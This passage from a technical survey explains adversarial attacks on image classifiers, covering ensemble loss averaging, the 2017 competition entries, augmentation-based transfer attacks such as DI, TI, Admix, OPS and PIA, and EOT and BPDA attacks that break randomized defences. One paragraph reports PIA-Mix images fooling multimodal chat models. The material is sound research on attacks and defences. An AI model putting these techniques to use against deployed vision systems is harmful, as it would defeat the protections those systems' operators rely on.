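- **averaged logits:** the cross-entropy of softmax(Σ w(k) · z_k)

Liu and colleagues wrote their objective with averaged probabilities, but in practice they computed a separate update for each network and summed them, which looks closer to averaging losses. TSAIL averaged the networks' logits, while Huang averaged the losses.

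The choice determines which surrogates the attack works on. Take two classes and two surrogates with equal weights. On surrogate A, the correct logit still leads the wrong one by 3. On surrogate B it trails by 5, so B is already fooled. The table gives the rate at which the combined loss rises as each surrogate's lead shrinks:

| What the attack averages | Push on A, still correct | Push on B, already fooled |
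|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.024 | 0.497 |
| Logits | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| Probabilities | 0.047 | 0.007 |

Averaging the losses weights the surrogate the attack has already fooled about 21 times as heavily as A, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the correct class's probability rises. Averaging the logits weights both surrogates equally, and averaging the probabilities weights A about seven times as heavily as the other surrogate. A drawback of averaging logits is that the ensemble here counts as fooled, with a combined lead of −1, even though A still gives the correct label.

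Dong and colleagues compared all three on four undefended networks, holding out each in turn as the victim. With MI-FGSM, the average success rate on the victims was 78.8% for logits, 75.4% for probabilities and 72.6% for losses. Logits also had the highest success rate on every victim with FGSM and I-FGSM. The example explains why averaging losses did worst, but by the same reasoning probabilities should have beaten logits, so something else must matter too.

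For targeted attacks, averaging probabilities has the opposite effect, because it weights each surrogate's gradient in proportion to the probability that surrogate gives the target label. If one surrogate gives the target 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, the attack pushes 90 times harder on the first, even though the first already favors the target. With averaged losses, the attack pushes ten times harder on the second. This is consistent with the results of FatFingers, the third-place team in the targeted track, which did better with averaged losses than with averaged probabilities.

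### Sangxia Huang's attack

Huang's untargeted attack extends the expected-loss objective to several networks:

maximise over δ the average, over surrogates i and random transformations T, of L(θ_i, T(x + δ), ŷ).

The label ŷ is a classifier's prediction for the clean image, since the contest did not give attackers the correct labels. Each step works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the current image.
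2. For each surrogate, estimate the average gradient from a few random transformations.
3. Average the results over the surrogates, with equal weights.
4. Take a sign step of preset size and clip, as in PGD.

The transformations are small random projective maps, which have eight parameters each and cover shifts, rotations, stretches and the distortion of a flat picture seen at an angle. Huang draws them separately for each surrogate and chose them to make the images more likely to fool unknown classifiers. When surrogates take inputs of different sizes, a resizing layer comes before the network.

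The noise comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who used it to escape the curved region of the loss surface near the original image. Adding a random step before the gradient step raised the white-box error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. A two-step iterative attack reached only 58.3%, so a gradient step was less effective than a random one as the first step.

The same random step reduced transfer. Images made on Inception v4 fooled the trained network 31.4% of the time with the step and 36.3% without it. But the random step used half of the budget, leaving the other half for the gradient step. In Huang's algorithm as written, the noise changes only where the attack computes its gradients and uses none of the budget, so the result of Tramèr and colleagues may not apply to it.

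The surrogates were five undefended networks (Inception v3, two ResNets, Inception-ResNet v2 and Xception) and two defended ones (an adversarially trained Inception v3 and an Inception-ResNet trained with ensemble adversarial training). TSAIL used four undefended and four defended networks. It weighted them equally, except for the adversarially trained Inception v3, which got a quarter of the weight of each of the others.

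Huang's attack follows a schedule, fixed in advance, of which surrogates take part in each step. Huang noticed that undefended networks were usually fooled within three or four steps, while defended ones took longer. Keeping the fooled networks in the ensemble helped little, so the later steps leave them out. This saves time, and the attack took a median of 421 of the 500 seconds allowed. It also corrects the main problem with averaging the losses, since a fooled network would otherwise dominate the gradient. Huang found the schedule and step sizes by trial and error on the practice images.

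A fixed schedule doesn't adjust when a particular image has fooled a particular network. FatFingers had a version that checked each surrogate's loss during the run and dropped those that no longer needed work. Wu, Gazo and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack*, used a similar rule in the attack that won a targeted contest in 2019. After every step, the attack gives zero weight to surrogates that already output the target label and divides the weight equally among the rest. With the same two surrogates, it scored 39.82 against 41.00 for plain PGD (lower is better). Wu and colleagues also changed the step size rule, so the weights may explain only part of the improvement.

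Huang tested the untargeted attack at ε = 16/255 on 18,000 photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. Inception v4, which was not a surrogate, mislabeled 91.7% of the attacked images. Two Inception v3 networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, also not surrogates, mislabeled 62.8% and 58.1%. In tests by Dong and colleagues, MI-FGSM with six surrogates fooled the same two networks 37.6% and 40.3% of the time. However, Dong and colleagues used only images that all their networks classified correctly, while Huang required this only of Inception v3, so some of Huang's successes must be images that the other networks would have mislabeled without an attack.

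### The results

These are the final scores of the five best untargeted attacks and the organisers' best baseline:

| Attack | Average | Worst case | Median seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 0.782 | 0.136 | 423 |
| Sangxia Huang | 0.777 | 0.341 | 421 |
| Stanford & Sun | 0.774 | 0.272 | 497 |
| iwiwi | 0.769 | 0.135 | 76 |
| toshi_k | 0.756 | 0.332 | 448 |
| FGSM baseline | 0.346 | 0.017 | 17 |

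TSAIL and Huang had nearly the same average score, but their worst-case scores differed widely, with Huang's the highest of any attack. Iwiwi was fast because it used a different method, a network the team trained to turn a clean image into an adversarial one in a single pass.

Huang's worst-case score can't be credited to augmentation because the two leading attacks differ in too many other ways. TSAIL used momentum, averaged logits and eight surrogates, while Huang used noise, averaged losses, seven surrogates and a schedule for dropping them. A worst-case score also depends on a single defence, which may differ between attacks.

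TSAIL's attack was apparently least successful against the team's own denoiser, HGD. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, quote its official success rate against HGD as 13.6%, the same as its worst-case score. Huang's attack fooled every defence, including HGD, at least 34.1% of the time.

TSAIL also won the targeted track, scoring 0.402 against Huang's 0.369 and 0.200 for the best baseline. Neither TSAIL nor Huang used augmentation in this track, so the gap between them is not evidence about its effect. Huang had tried it and found that it severely reduced success even on the surrogates, which typically gave a wrong label other than the target. TSAIL observed no transfer of target labels between networks and attacked a few widely used ones, a sensible choice because so many defences built on them. Every targeted attack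 had a worst-case score of zero.

### A test of augmentation alone

Xie and colleagues ran the comparison that the contest could not provide. They took TSAIL's surrogates, weights and number of steps, and added one change: at each step, with probability 0.4, the attack computes its gradient on a randomly resized and padded copy of the image. The victims were their reproductions of the top three defences, along with three baseline networks that were also among the surrogates. Success rates, in per cent, were:

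| Victim | I-FGSM | I-FGSM, augmented | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD (1st) | 14.0 | 22.7 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| Random resizing and padding (2nd) | 35.6 | 58.4 | 45.7 | 69.8 |
| Anil Thomas (3rd) | 30.9 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 64.4 |
| Three baselines, average | 97.9 | 93.2 | 97.1 | 94.5 |

Xie and colleagues report that augmentation raised MI-FGSM's average success rate over all six victims from 66.4% to 73.0%. That average understates the gain in transfer because it includes the baselines, which were surrogates, and augmentation slightly weakened the attack on those. Over the three real defences, the average rose from 35.7% to 51.4%. On these defences, adding augmentation to I-FGSM raised the average by 16 points, while adding momentum raised it by 9.

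The largest gain was against the second-placed defence, which randomly resizes and pads images, as the attack does. Part of that gain may come from this match. A second experiment avoids the problem because none of its target networks transforms the image. Xie and colleagues attacked six of seven networks at ε = 15/255 and tested the images on the seventh. Augmentation raised MI-FGSM's average success rate from 64.4% to 78.2% on the four undefended networks and from 21.6% to 42.8% on the three trained with ensemble adversarial training.

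Against HGD, however, augmentation added only 5 points to MI-FGSM, while Huang's attack beat TSAIL's by at least 20 points on the same defence. Huang used different transformations and several copies per step, which may account for some of the remaining gap. The noise, the choice of surrogates and the schedule could also have contributed, and Huang's published tests do not separate their effects.

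## Which augmentations help an attack fool networks the attacker has never seen?

Iterative attacks overfit the surrogate, so I-FGSM fools unseen networks less often than a single FGSM step does. Adding a random start, as PGD does, didn't help in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019). Images made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 17.3% of the time with PGD and 20.7% with I-FGSM.

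Since 2018, the usual way to fool unseen networks has been to compute the gradients on transformed copies of the image. Most of these attacks use the momentum method, MI-FGSM, with 10 steps and ε = 16/255. They differ in the transformation and in the number of copies per step.

### Copies as extra networks

Lin and colleagues extend the comparison with overfitting. More training data reduces overfitting in a network, and the attacker's equivalent of more data is more surrogate networks, which take a lot of computation to train.

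Their solution is an implicit ensemble, which treats the surrogate applied to a transformed copy of the image as another network. They call this model augmentation and require that the transformation T barely change the loss.

A useful transformation T leaves the image recognisable to the surrogate but changes the gradient of the loss. If L(T(x)) equalled L(x) for every image x, their gradients would also be equal, and the transformed copy would add nothing.

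Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to justify model augmentation theoretically in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*. They define the distance between two classifiers as the difference in their average loss. They reason that the surrogate and victim are close because both have a low loss, so the attacker should sample other classifiers near the surrogate. But two networks with the same average loss have a distance of zero even if they fail on entirely different images. A small distance therefore doesn't imply that the same perturbation fools both networks, and the case for model augmentation rests on experiments.

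### Broad peaks as a rival explanation

Xie and colleagues suggested a different reason. Networks trained on the same data may have similar decision boundaries. An image that stays adversarial under small transformations lies in a larger adversarial region, which is more likely to overlap with the adversarial region of the victim network.

Later work describes this as flatness. *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, by Tao, Peng and Wang, cites a strong correlation between flat loss surfaces and transfer. Suppose the surrogate's loss has a narrow peak of height 3, which falls by 1 for every 0.01 of distance from the peak, and a broad peak of height 2, which falls by only 0.1 over the same distance. If the victim's loss surface is the same but shifted by 0.02, the image at the surrogate's narrow peak has a loss of 1 on the victim, while the image at the broad peak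 has a loss of 1.8.

Some attacks look for broad peaks directly. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) maximises the loss at the worst nearby point:

maximise over δ the minimum over n of L(θ, x + δ + n, y), with a separate limit on n.

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, RAP fooled VGG-16 87.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for momentum alone.

The two explanations overlap, because averaging over small transformations also penalises narrow peaks. But if only flatness mattered, averaging over random noise should work about as well as averaging over a well-chosen transformation. Guo and colleagues tested attacks of both kinds, using ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a vision transformer (ViT) as the victim. An attack that averages gradients over random noise (VMI) succeeded 28.3% of the time, and one that seeks flat peaks (PGN) succeeded 32.5% of the time. Three attacks that cut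 up or warp the image had success rates of 41.1% to 56.1%.

This suggests that the choice of transformation has an effect beyond any flattening, although the attacks also used different amounts of computation. Flatness may still help attacks transfer. NCS, a newer attack related to PGN, reached a 43.3% success rate on the transformer. Against NRP, a defence that purifies the image before classification, it succeeded 64.2% of the time, more than any of the four earlier transformation attacks in the comparison.

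### Resizing, shifting and darkening

The diverse-inputs attack (DI) is the random resizing and padding that Xie and colleagues tried on the 2017 defences. It computes one gradient per step, with probability p on a copy enlarged from 299 to at most 329 pixels and padded with zeros to 330. Without momentum, the step is

x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇L(T(x; p)))).

"Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity" gives two reasons for randomly resizing and padding the image during the attack. Augmentation reduces overfitting in training, and simple transformations often make adversarial images harmless, so the transformed copies are hard cases useful for optimizing the attack. The paper also tests rotation and flipping, but resizing with padding transfers best. Raising p, the probability of transforming the image at each step, increases success on unseen networks and lowers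 it on the surrogates, so the paper recommends p = 1 against a completely unfamiliar victim.

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, started from the observation that defended networks rely on different parts of the image than ordinary ones. To make the perturbation depend less on exact positions, their translation-invariant attack (TI) maximises a weighted sum over shifted copies:

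maximise over δ the sum of w(i, j) · L(θ, T(i, j)(x + δ), y),

where T(i, j) shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other. With shifts of up to 7 pixels each way, this requires 225 copies per step. An approximation reduces the number to one:

1. By the chain rule, the gradient from each copy has to be shifted back by (−i, −j) before it is added to the sum.
2. Assume that the gradient on a shifted copy is nearly the same array of numbers as the gradient g on the unshifted image.
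3. The sum then becomes a weighted average of shifted versions of g, which is g blurred with the weights w. In symbols, it is W ∗ g, a convolution.

If three neighbouring pixels have gradients 2, −1 and 2, and the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, the middle value becomes ¼ · 2 − ½ · 1 + ¼ · 2 = 0.5. Its sign flips, so the attack moves all three pixels in the same direction and the perturbation becomes smoother.

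Step 2 assumes that the gradient stays in place when the image shifts, which is questionable. If a network ignored shifts completely, the gradient would move with the image, so shifting it back would return g exactly and the average would not be blurred. Dong, Pang and colleagues support the assumption by showing that the loss hardly changes under shifts of up to 10 pixels, but this is weak evidence that the gradient stays in place. The blur probably helps because it favours smooth perturbations, whether or not it approximates an average over shifts.

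Blur weights that decline with distance from the centre worked better than equal weights. Against defended networks, the attack's success rose until the blur covered 15 by 15 pixels, then levelled off. The paper used a 7 by 7 blur against ordinary networks.

The scale-invariant attack (SI), by Lin and colleagues, changes the brightness of the copies, not their size. It averages the gradients of L(θ, (x + δ)/2ⁱ, y) for i = 0 to 4, so the darkest copy has one sixteenth of the original brightness. Lin and colleagues chose brightness because multiplying the pixel values by anything from 0.1 to 1.3 barely changed the average loss of four networks. The darkest copy, at 0.0625, falls just outside that range. They don't know why networks tolerate such darkening, but suspect batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network.

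The original experiments used the three networks from ensemble adversarial training as victims. These are the average success rates, in per cent, before and after adding each transformation:

| Transformation added | Inception v3 as the only surrogate | Four undefended surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing and padding (DI) | 7.3 → 11.8 | 43.9 → 58.4 |
| Blurred gradient (TI) | 15.8 → 32.2 | 43.9 → 73.5 |
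| Darkened copies (SI) | 10.7 → 26.3 | 79.6 → 93.5 |

The budget was 16/255, except in the single-surrogate test of DI, which used 15/255. Dong, Pang and colleagues ran the four-surrogate test of DI. The starting points differ partly because Xie and colleagues used only images that every network classified correctly. In the last row, Lin and colleagues added both Nesterov momentum and the darkened copies to a four-surrogate attack that already included DI and TI. Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at the point to which the accumulated momentum would move the image. In the single-surrogate test in that row, the before and after figures both use Nesterov momentum, so the gain comes from the darkened copies alone.

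DI and TI together fooled eight defences, including the three best from the 2017 competition, 82% of the time on average. Momentum alone fooled them 46% of the time. All of the attack images were made using only undefended surrogates.

### Adding other images or frequency noise

Resizing, shifting and darkening use only the image under attack. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, add a faint picture from another class to each copy but keep the original label:

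maximise over δ the average over i and x′ of L(θ, (x + δ + 0.2x′)/2ⁱ, y).

Here x′ is one of three randomly chosen images, and i runs from 0 to 4 as in SI, so each step computes 15 gradients. Without x′, Admix is identical to SI.

The idea came from mixup, a training method that blends two images and their labels. Plain mixup lowered the attack's success on the surrogate, Inception v3, from 100% to 71.8% and raised it on Inception v4 only from 43.6% to 44.2%. The suspected causes were that it used too much of the second image and that the mixed label introduced gradients for the wrong class. Keeping the original label improved mixup, and making the original image dominant improved it further.

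Attacks crafted on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time with TI, 64.3% with DI, 69.4% with SI and 82.6% with Admix. Admix computes three times as many gradients as SI, but this explains at most part of its advantage, because Admix still transfers better when it adds only one image and computes the same five gradients per step as SI.

Wang, He and colleagues think the added picture moves the copy closer to a decision boundary, where the gradient is a better guide to crossing it. To test this, they replaced the faint overlay with a pasted patch, which brings in another class without necessarily moving the image towards the boundary. The patches made the attack stronger than SI against ordinary networks but weaker against defended ones, and much weaker than Admix against both. This fits their explanation, but a patch also hides part of the object, which could weaken the attack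 by itself.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, argue that transformations of the pixels don't produce sufficiently different networks. Their spectrum simulation attack converts the image into frequency components, changes those at random and converts them back:

T(x) = F⁻¹(M ⊙ F(x + noise)),

where F is the frequency transform and M multiplies each component by its own random factor. As evidence of diversity, they compare maps of how strongly the loss depends on each frequency. These maps vary between ordinary networks, and the transformation produces similar variety from a single surrogate.

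### Cutting, warping and learned sequences

Block-based attacks transform parts of the image separately. SIA divides the image into blocks, applies a separate random operation to each, and puts the blocks back together. BSR shuffles the blocks and rotates each one slightly. Both are meant to vary the image more than a single operation on the whole image would, while keeping a recognisable part of the object in each block. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (2026) applies the same local approach to the perturbation, to keep the attack from following a single gradient path into a local optimum.

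DeCoWA bends the image smoothly. Each point u of the copy takes its colour from a displaced point of the original, T(x)(u) = x(u + d(u)), and the displacement d is limited so that the object stays recognisable. DeCoWA was designed for transfer between different kinds of network, such as from convolutional networks to transformers. In tests by Guo and colleagues with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, it fooled the vision transformer 56.1% of the time, compared with 42.5% for SIA. SIA did slightly better on ResNet-101, which is closely related to the surrogate, with 86.4% to DeCoWA's 84.8%.

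An attacker can search for a good combination of transformations instead of designing a single one by hand. *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) first tested which operations improved transfer. Only the affine ones did, so its search uses shears, shifts, rotations and flips.

*Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) introduces L2T, which keeps searching while the attack runs. The reasoning is that the best transformation may change as the adversarial image does. At each step, L2T:

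1. draws several sequences of operations according to a table of probabilities p;
2. averages the gradients over the resulting copies and updates the adversarial image;
3. updates p by gradient ascent, so that operations that raise the loss become more likely.

The best p depends on the adversarial image it leads to, so one optimization problem is nested inside another. L2T avoids solving the inner problem in full by alternating single steps on the two problems.

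### OPS

Operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation (OPS), by Guo and colleagues, drops the learning and samples widely. Its basic operators include common training augmentations, the darkening from SI, and the resizing and padding from DI. Each copy passes through a chain of one to four of these operators, with all four lengths equally represented in the pool. Before that, the attack adds random noise n of up to 0.5 to 3 times ε:

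maximise over δ the average over n and T of L(θ, T(x + δ + n), y).

The noise exists only in the copies, so it may exceed the budget. At each step, the attack draws Nₑ noise patterns and Nₚ operator chains for each pattern, and also computes one gradient on the unaltered image. That makes Nₑ · Nₚ + 1 gradients per step. These are the results with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, ε = 16/255 and 10 steps:

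| Nₑ and Nₚ | Gradients in the whole attack | Success on ViT | Success on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 each | 260 | 58.7% | 47.1% |
| 10 each | 1,010 | 71.2% | 50.3% |
| 30 each | 9,010 | 76.3% | 52.2% |

On ViT, even the smallest version beat every earlier attack in the comparison, the best of which was DeCoWA at 56.1%. Success levelled off at about 20 noise patterns and 20 chains.

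With very few copies, however, OPS did worse than DI for the same running time. Guo and colleagues explain that most of OPS's operators are weaker than DI's resizing and padding, so a small sample may miss the good ones.

Their ablation is also relevant to the flatness explanation. For a given number of copies, it hardly mattered whether they added noise patterns or operator chains. The attack draws new chains for each noise pattern, so 25 copies always contain 25 chains but can contain anywhere from one to 25 noise patterns. Additional noise patterns therefore seem to add little on images. They helped more on 3D point clouds, where the operators were mostly rigid movements and so fairly similar. Neither test removed the noise entirely, which would be the clearest way to measure its contribution.

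The sampling also works with other update rules. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) keeps the OPS loop but replaces the sign step with one that scales each pixel's momentum by a factor that can only shrink during the run.

### The perspective-invariant attack of 2026

In August 2026, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, returned to a single transformation of the whole image. Their attack, PIA, distorts each copy as if the camera had moved. A point (u, v) goes to

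u′ = (a₁u + a₂v + a₃) / (a₇u + a₈v + 1)

v′ = (a₄u + a₅v + a₆) / (a₇u + a₈v + 1).

The attack moves the image's four corners at random, by up to 30% of the image's height or width, and solves for the eight coefficients, a₁ to a₈, of the perspective map that moves them there. If a₇ and a₈ are zero, the map is affine and parallel lines stay parallel.

Liang and colleagues estimate that four independently chosen corners produce an affine map about 1.4 times in 100,000. To include simpler movements, PIA chooses all four corners freely in only 40% of copies. In 30%, it chooses three and completes a parallelogram, in 20% it chooses two and completes a rectangle, and in 10% it shifts the whole image. It uses 20 copies in each of 10 steps, for a total of 200 gradients.

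Huang's 2017 competition entry already used random projective maps with eight parameters, although the PIA paper describes perspective as overlooked by earlier attacks. PIA's maps are much stronger, and its deliberate mixture of simple and complex movements is new.

The ablations used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and averaged success over eight networks, including ResNet-50. Shifts alone reached 73.6%, rectangles 75.2%, parallelograms 76.9% and free corners 80.7%. Setting the perspective terms a₇ and a₈ to zero in the free-corner version lowered success to 77.0%, so perspective contributed nearly 4 points. The mixture reached 82.9%, but only when weighted toward the more complex movements. With the proportions reversed, it reached 80.3%, slightly less than free corners alone.

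PIA-Mix replaces about half of the copies with copies made by SID, an attack that resizes the image to several scales and blends parts of it locally. This raised the average to 85.5% without increasing the number of copies. Adding BSR and SIA to the mixture gave 85.2%.

Liang and colleagues also gave 100 of the images to three older multimodal chat models and asked each to name the main object. For images altered with PIA-Mix, a judging model marked 79 answers wrong for Qwen2-VL, 79 for Claude 3.5 and 67 for GPT-4o. The comparison doesn't include unaltered images, so these counts include any objects the models would have misnamed anyway.

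### Why did newer transformations overtake the early ones?

Most explanations of why some augmentations work better involve the diversity of the copies they produce. Resizing or shifting an entire image has only a few adjustable parameters, so the copies are similar, and their gradients may be too. If an attack cuts the image into nine blocks and chooses one of ten operations for each, it has a billion possible copies. Applying several operations in sequence multiplies the possibilities in the same way.

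But the early attacks also used fewer copies, which accounts for part of the difference. The following averages are from tests by Liang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and four transformer-based networks as victims. Ordinary convolutional victims are less informative because the better attacks fool them nearly every time.

| Attack | Copies per step | Average success |
|---|---|---|
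| Momentum alone | 1 | 19.0% |
| TI (blurred gradient) | 1 | 26.3% |
| DI (resizing and padding) | 1 | 27.9% |
| PIA, shifts only | 20 | 50.3% |
| SIA (separately transformed blocks) | 20 | 53.1% |
| BSR (shuffled, rotated blocks) | 20 | 55.4% |
| SID (several scales, local blending) | 20 | 65.1% |
| PIA | 20 | 66.4% |
| PIA-Mix | 20 | 71.5% |
| L2T | up to 225 | 82.1% |
| OPS | 200 | 86.7% |

Random shifts of the whole image (PIA), one of the simplest global transformations, come within about 5 points of the block-based attacks when both use the same number of copies. PIA also does nearly twice as well as TI, which was meant to approximate an average over shifts, though PIA's shifts are far larger. Liang and colleagues also report a run labelled MI-PIA, which averages only 33.2% on these victims. If that run used a single copy per step, which they don't specify, most of PIA's lead over DI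 comes from the additional copies.

PIA transforms the whole image and beats both block-based attacks, so transformations don't need to be local. Combining different transformations does help, as PIA-Mix shows with the number of copies held fixed. The lead of L2T and OPS is harder to interpret because they use about ten times as many copies. In the same tests, OPS took 6.3 seconds per image and PIA took 0.7. Adding PIA's transformation to the already broad OPS pool still raised the average over all eight networks from 93.2% to 94.2%.

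### How strong can a transformation be?

If a transformation is too weak, the copies have nearly the same gradient as the original, and if it is too strong, the surrogate no longer recognises the object. Too strong a transformation probably does more harm than wasting a few copies, because copies that the surrogate misclassifies even without a perturbation can dominate the gradient, just as an already fooled surrogate dominates an average of losses.

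Augmentations usually work best at moderate strength. Admix transferred best when the added picture had about a fifth of its normal brightness. PIA averaged 76.2% when each corner could move by up to 5% of the image's side, 82.9% at 30% and 78.1% at 45%. How strong an augmentation can usefully be depends on the kind of change. A 30% movement on a 299-pixel image is about 90 pixels, far more than the 7-pixel shifts behind TI's blur, but the surrogate apparently still recognises enough of the copies.

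More flexible distortions don't always help an attack transfer better. Liang and colleagues compared several distortions with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ConViT, a transformer with some convolutional features, as the victim. Momentum alone succeeded 13.7% of the time. Elastic distortion, which can move each small region separately, reached 23.0%, and a smoother warp called a thin-plate spline reached 37.5%. Affine and perspective maps have far fewer adjustable parameters, but they reached 41.3% and 49.3%. Liang and colleagues argue that free-form warping disturbs the object's geometry and with it the direction of the gradient, whereas a perspective map keeps straight lines straight.

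Even when the augmentation strength is well chosen, every augmented copy passes through the same weights. In the OPS experiments, using nearly 35 times as many gradients raised attack success by 17.6 points on the vision transformer but by only 5.1 points on the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

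## When does averaging over augmentations break a defence that alters images at random?

The obvious attack on a defence that transforms images at random is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over copies of the image altered by the defence's own transformations. EOT has broken many such defences. But ordinary PGD also breaks several of them, and simple averaging leaves too much noise in the gradient when the defence is among the most heavily randomised.

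### Twelve thousand patterns

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, describe the defence that came second in the 2017 competition. For a classifier that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, it works as follows:

1. Draw a whole number r from 299 to 330 and resize the image to r by r.
2. Place the result at a random position on a black canvas of 331 by 331.
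3. Classify the canvas.

An image of side r fits on the canvas in (332 − r)² positions, so there are 33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The classifier needs no retraining. With the defence, Inception v3 still correctly classified 97.3% of the clean photographs it had classified correctly without it.

Xie and colleagues reasoned that iterative attacks overfit the exact network they run on, so a small transformation should ruin the perturbation, and that the attacker cannot know which transformation the defence will apply. The strongest attack would have to fool the network under all 12,528 patterns at once. They called this "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge.

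They tested an attack on 21 fixed patterns instead: five sizes in five positions each, except that the largest size fits in only one. Two of the attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, are iterative and look for the smallest L2 change that crosses the decision boundary. These are the results for Inception v3 on 500 images:

| Attack | Accuracy on the 21 attacked patterns | Accuracy on fresh random patterns |
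|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 10 brightness levels | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.6% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.6% | 62.9% |

The iterative attacks fooled the classifier on the patterns used to compute them and mostly failed on the rest. The number of patterns cannot be the whole reason, because the same thing happened in another test where Xie and colleagues allowed only four patterns, which differed by a shift of one pixel. Carlini and Wagner's attack, computed on three of them, left 70.2% accuracy on the fourth, and DeepFool left 97.2%. A likelier explanation is that both attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can undo them. FGSM makes the largest change allowed, and it was almost as effective on new patterns.

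### The averaged attack

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defence with EOT. The defence's accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, about 8 brightness levels. They counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

They attribute the earlier failure to the attack overfitting to its 21 patterns. EOT draws new patterns at every step, so the perturbation cannot rely on quirks of a fixed few. The attack doesn't have to sample every pattern, just as a classifier can learn to recognise dogs without training on images of every dog.

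The defence was one of nine that Athalye and colleagues examined from a single 2018 conference. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking caused by their design, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. One of the six, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off activations. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues summed ten gradients per step, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero at the same perturbation budget.

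### A substitute for missing derivatives

Some random defences include steps with no useful derivative. Image quilting, for example, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. More samples don't help here, because an average of useless gradients is still useless. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses a smooth substitute on the backward pass only. With the identity as the substitute for a step g, the approximation is

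gradient of L(g(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of L, evaluated at the image g(x).

A defence that rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1) changes a value of 0.48 to 3/7, or about 0.43. BPDA computes the gradient on the rounded image. If that gradient is positive, the attack raises the original value, even though the first small steps don't change the rounded value. Once the original value reaches 0.51, it rounds to 4/7, or about 0.57. The classifier's input has then changed by 0.14, more than four times a budget of 8/255.

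The forward pass has to use the defence's real step. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed entirely, presumably because it was then attacking a different defence. For image quilting, they combined EOT with the identity substitute. This reduced accuracy to zero for the strongest defence in quilting's group, at the smallest budget the defence's designers had considered.

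### The Barrage of Random Transforms

One response was to add much more randomness. The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), published in 2019, selects at random from 25 kinds of transformation, including noise, blur, colour changes, JPEG compression and geometric distortion. It applies the selected transformations in a random order, each at a random strength. This is meant to prevent any single perturbation from surviving so many combinations. The paper reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training on ImageNet.

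BaRT's developers tested it with PGD, EOT and BPDA, using small networks trained to imitate the transformations in place of them on the backward pass. As they added transformations, successive PGD steps became nearly perpendicular to one another, which they took as evidence that no suitable perturbation existed. But noisy or wrong gradients would produce the same pattern.

Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT, because its code and weights were not public, and attacked it on Imagenette at 16/255. The attack left 52.32% accuracy with the imitation networks, but only 36.49% when it treated each transformation as the identity in computing gradients. Using exact derivatives where they exist and imitations for the rest left 25.24%. Besides the imitation networks' short reach, they suggest three other causes for the networks' weaker attack: training may have settled on a poor imitation, the networks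 were trained on untouched images but received partly transformed ones during the attack, and one bad derivative in a chain of transformations can spoil the whole gradient.

They then removed the derivative problem altogether by building a defence from 33 differentiable transformations, and used an automated search to find the strengths and probabilities that made it most robust. The remaining obstacle was the variance of the gradient from one random copy to the next. They reduced it, or its effect, with three changes to PGD with EOT:

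- **The loss.** They average the logits over the copies and maximise the margin loss. This weights every copy equally, whereas an average of cross-entropy losses favours the copies that the attack has already fooled.
- **The backward pass.** A ResNet adds each block's input to its output through a skip connection. The attack halves the gradient that comes through the blocks, so that the skip connections count for more. This trick comes from transfer attacks. It suits a random defence because the perturbation must also work on transformations that the attacker did not sample.
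- **The momentum.** The attack keeps six running totals of past gradient signs, each with its own rate of decay, and steps along their average.

These are the accuracies that each attack left:

| Attack | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| With the three changes | 6.34% | 29.91% |

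On Imagenette, the new momentum alone lowered accuracy to 23%, while the other two changes without any momentum lowered it only to 51%. Of the loss functions compared, the one with the least gradient variance gave the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, PGD with EOT was already nearly as strong as the attack with these changes, which lowered accuracy by only 4 more points.

AutoAttack did badly partly because it usually stops working on an image after one misclassification, which may be due to chance when the defence is random. Even when Sitawarin and colleagues counted every image misclassified at least once during the attack as a success for AutoAttack, the defence kept 77.34% accuracy on Imagenette.

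### When ordinary PGD is enough

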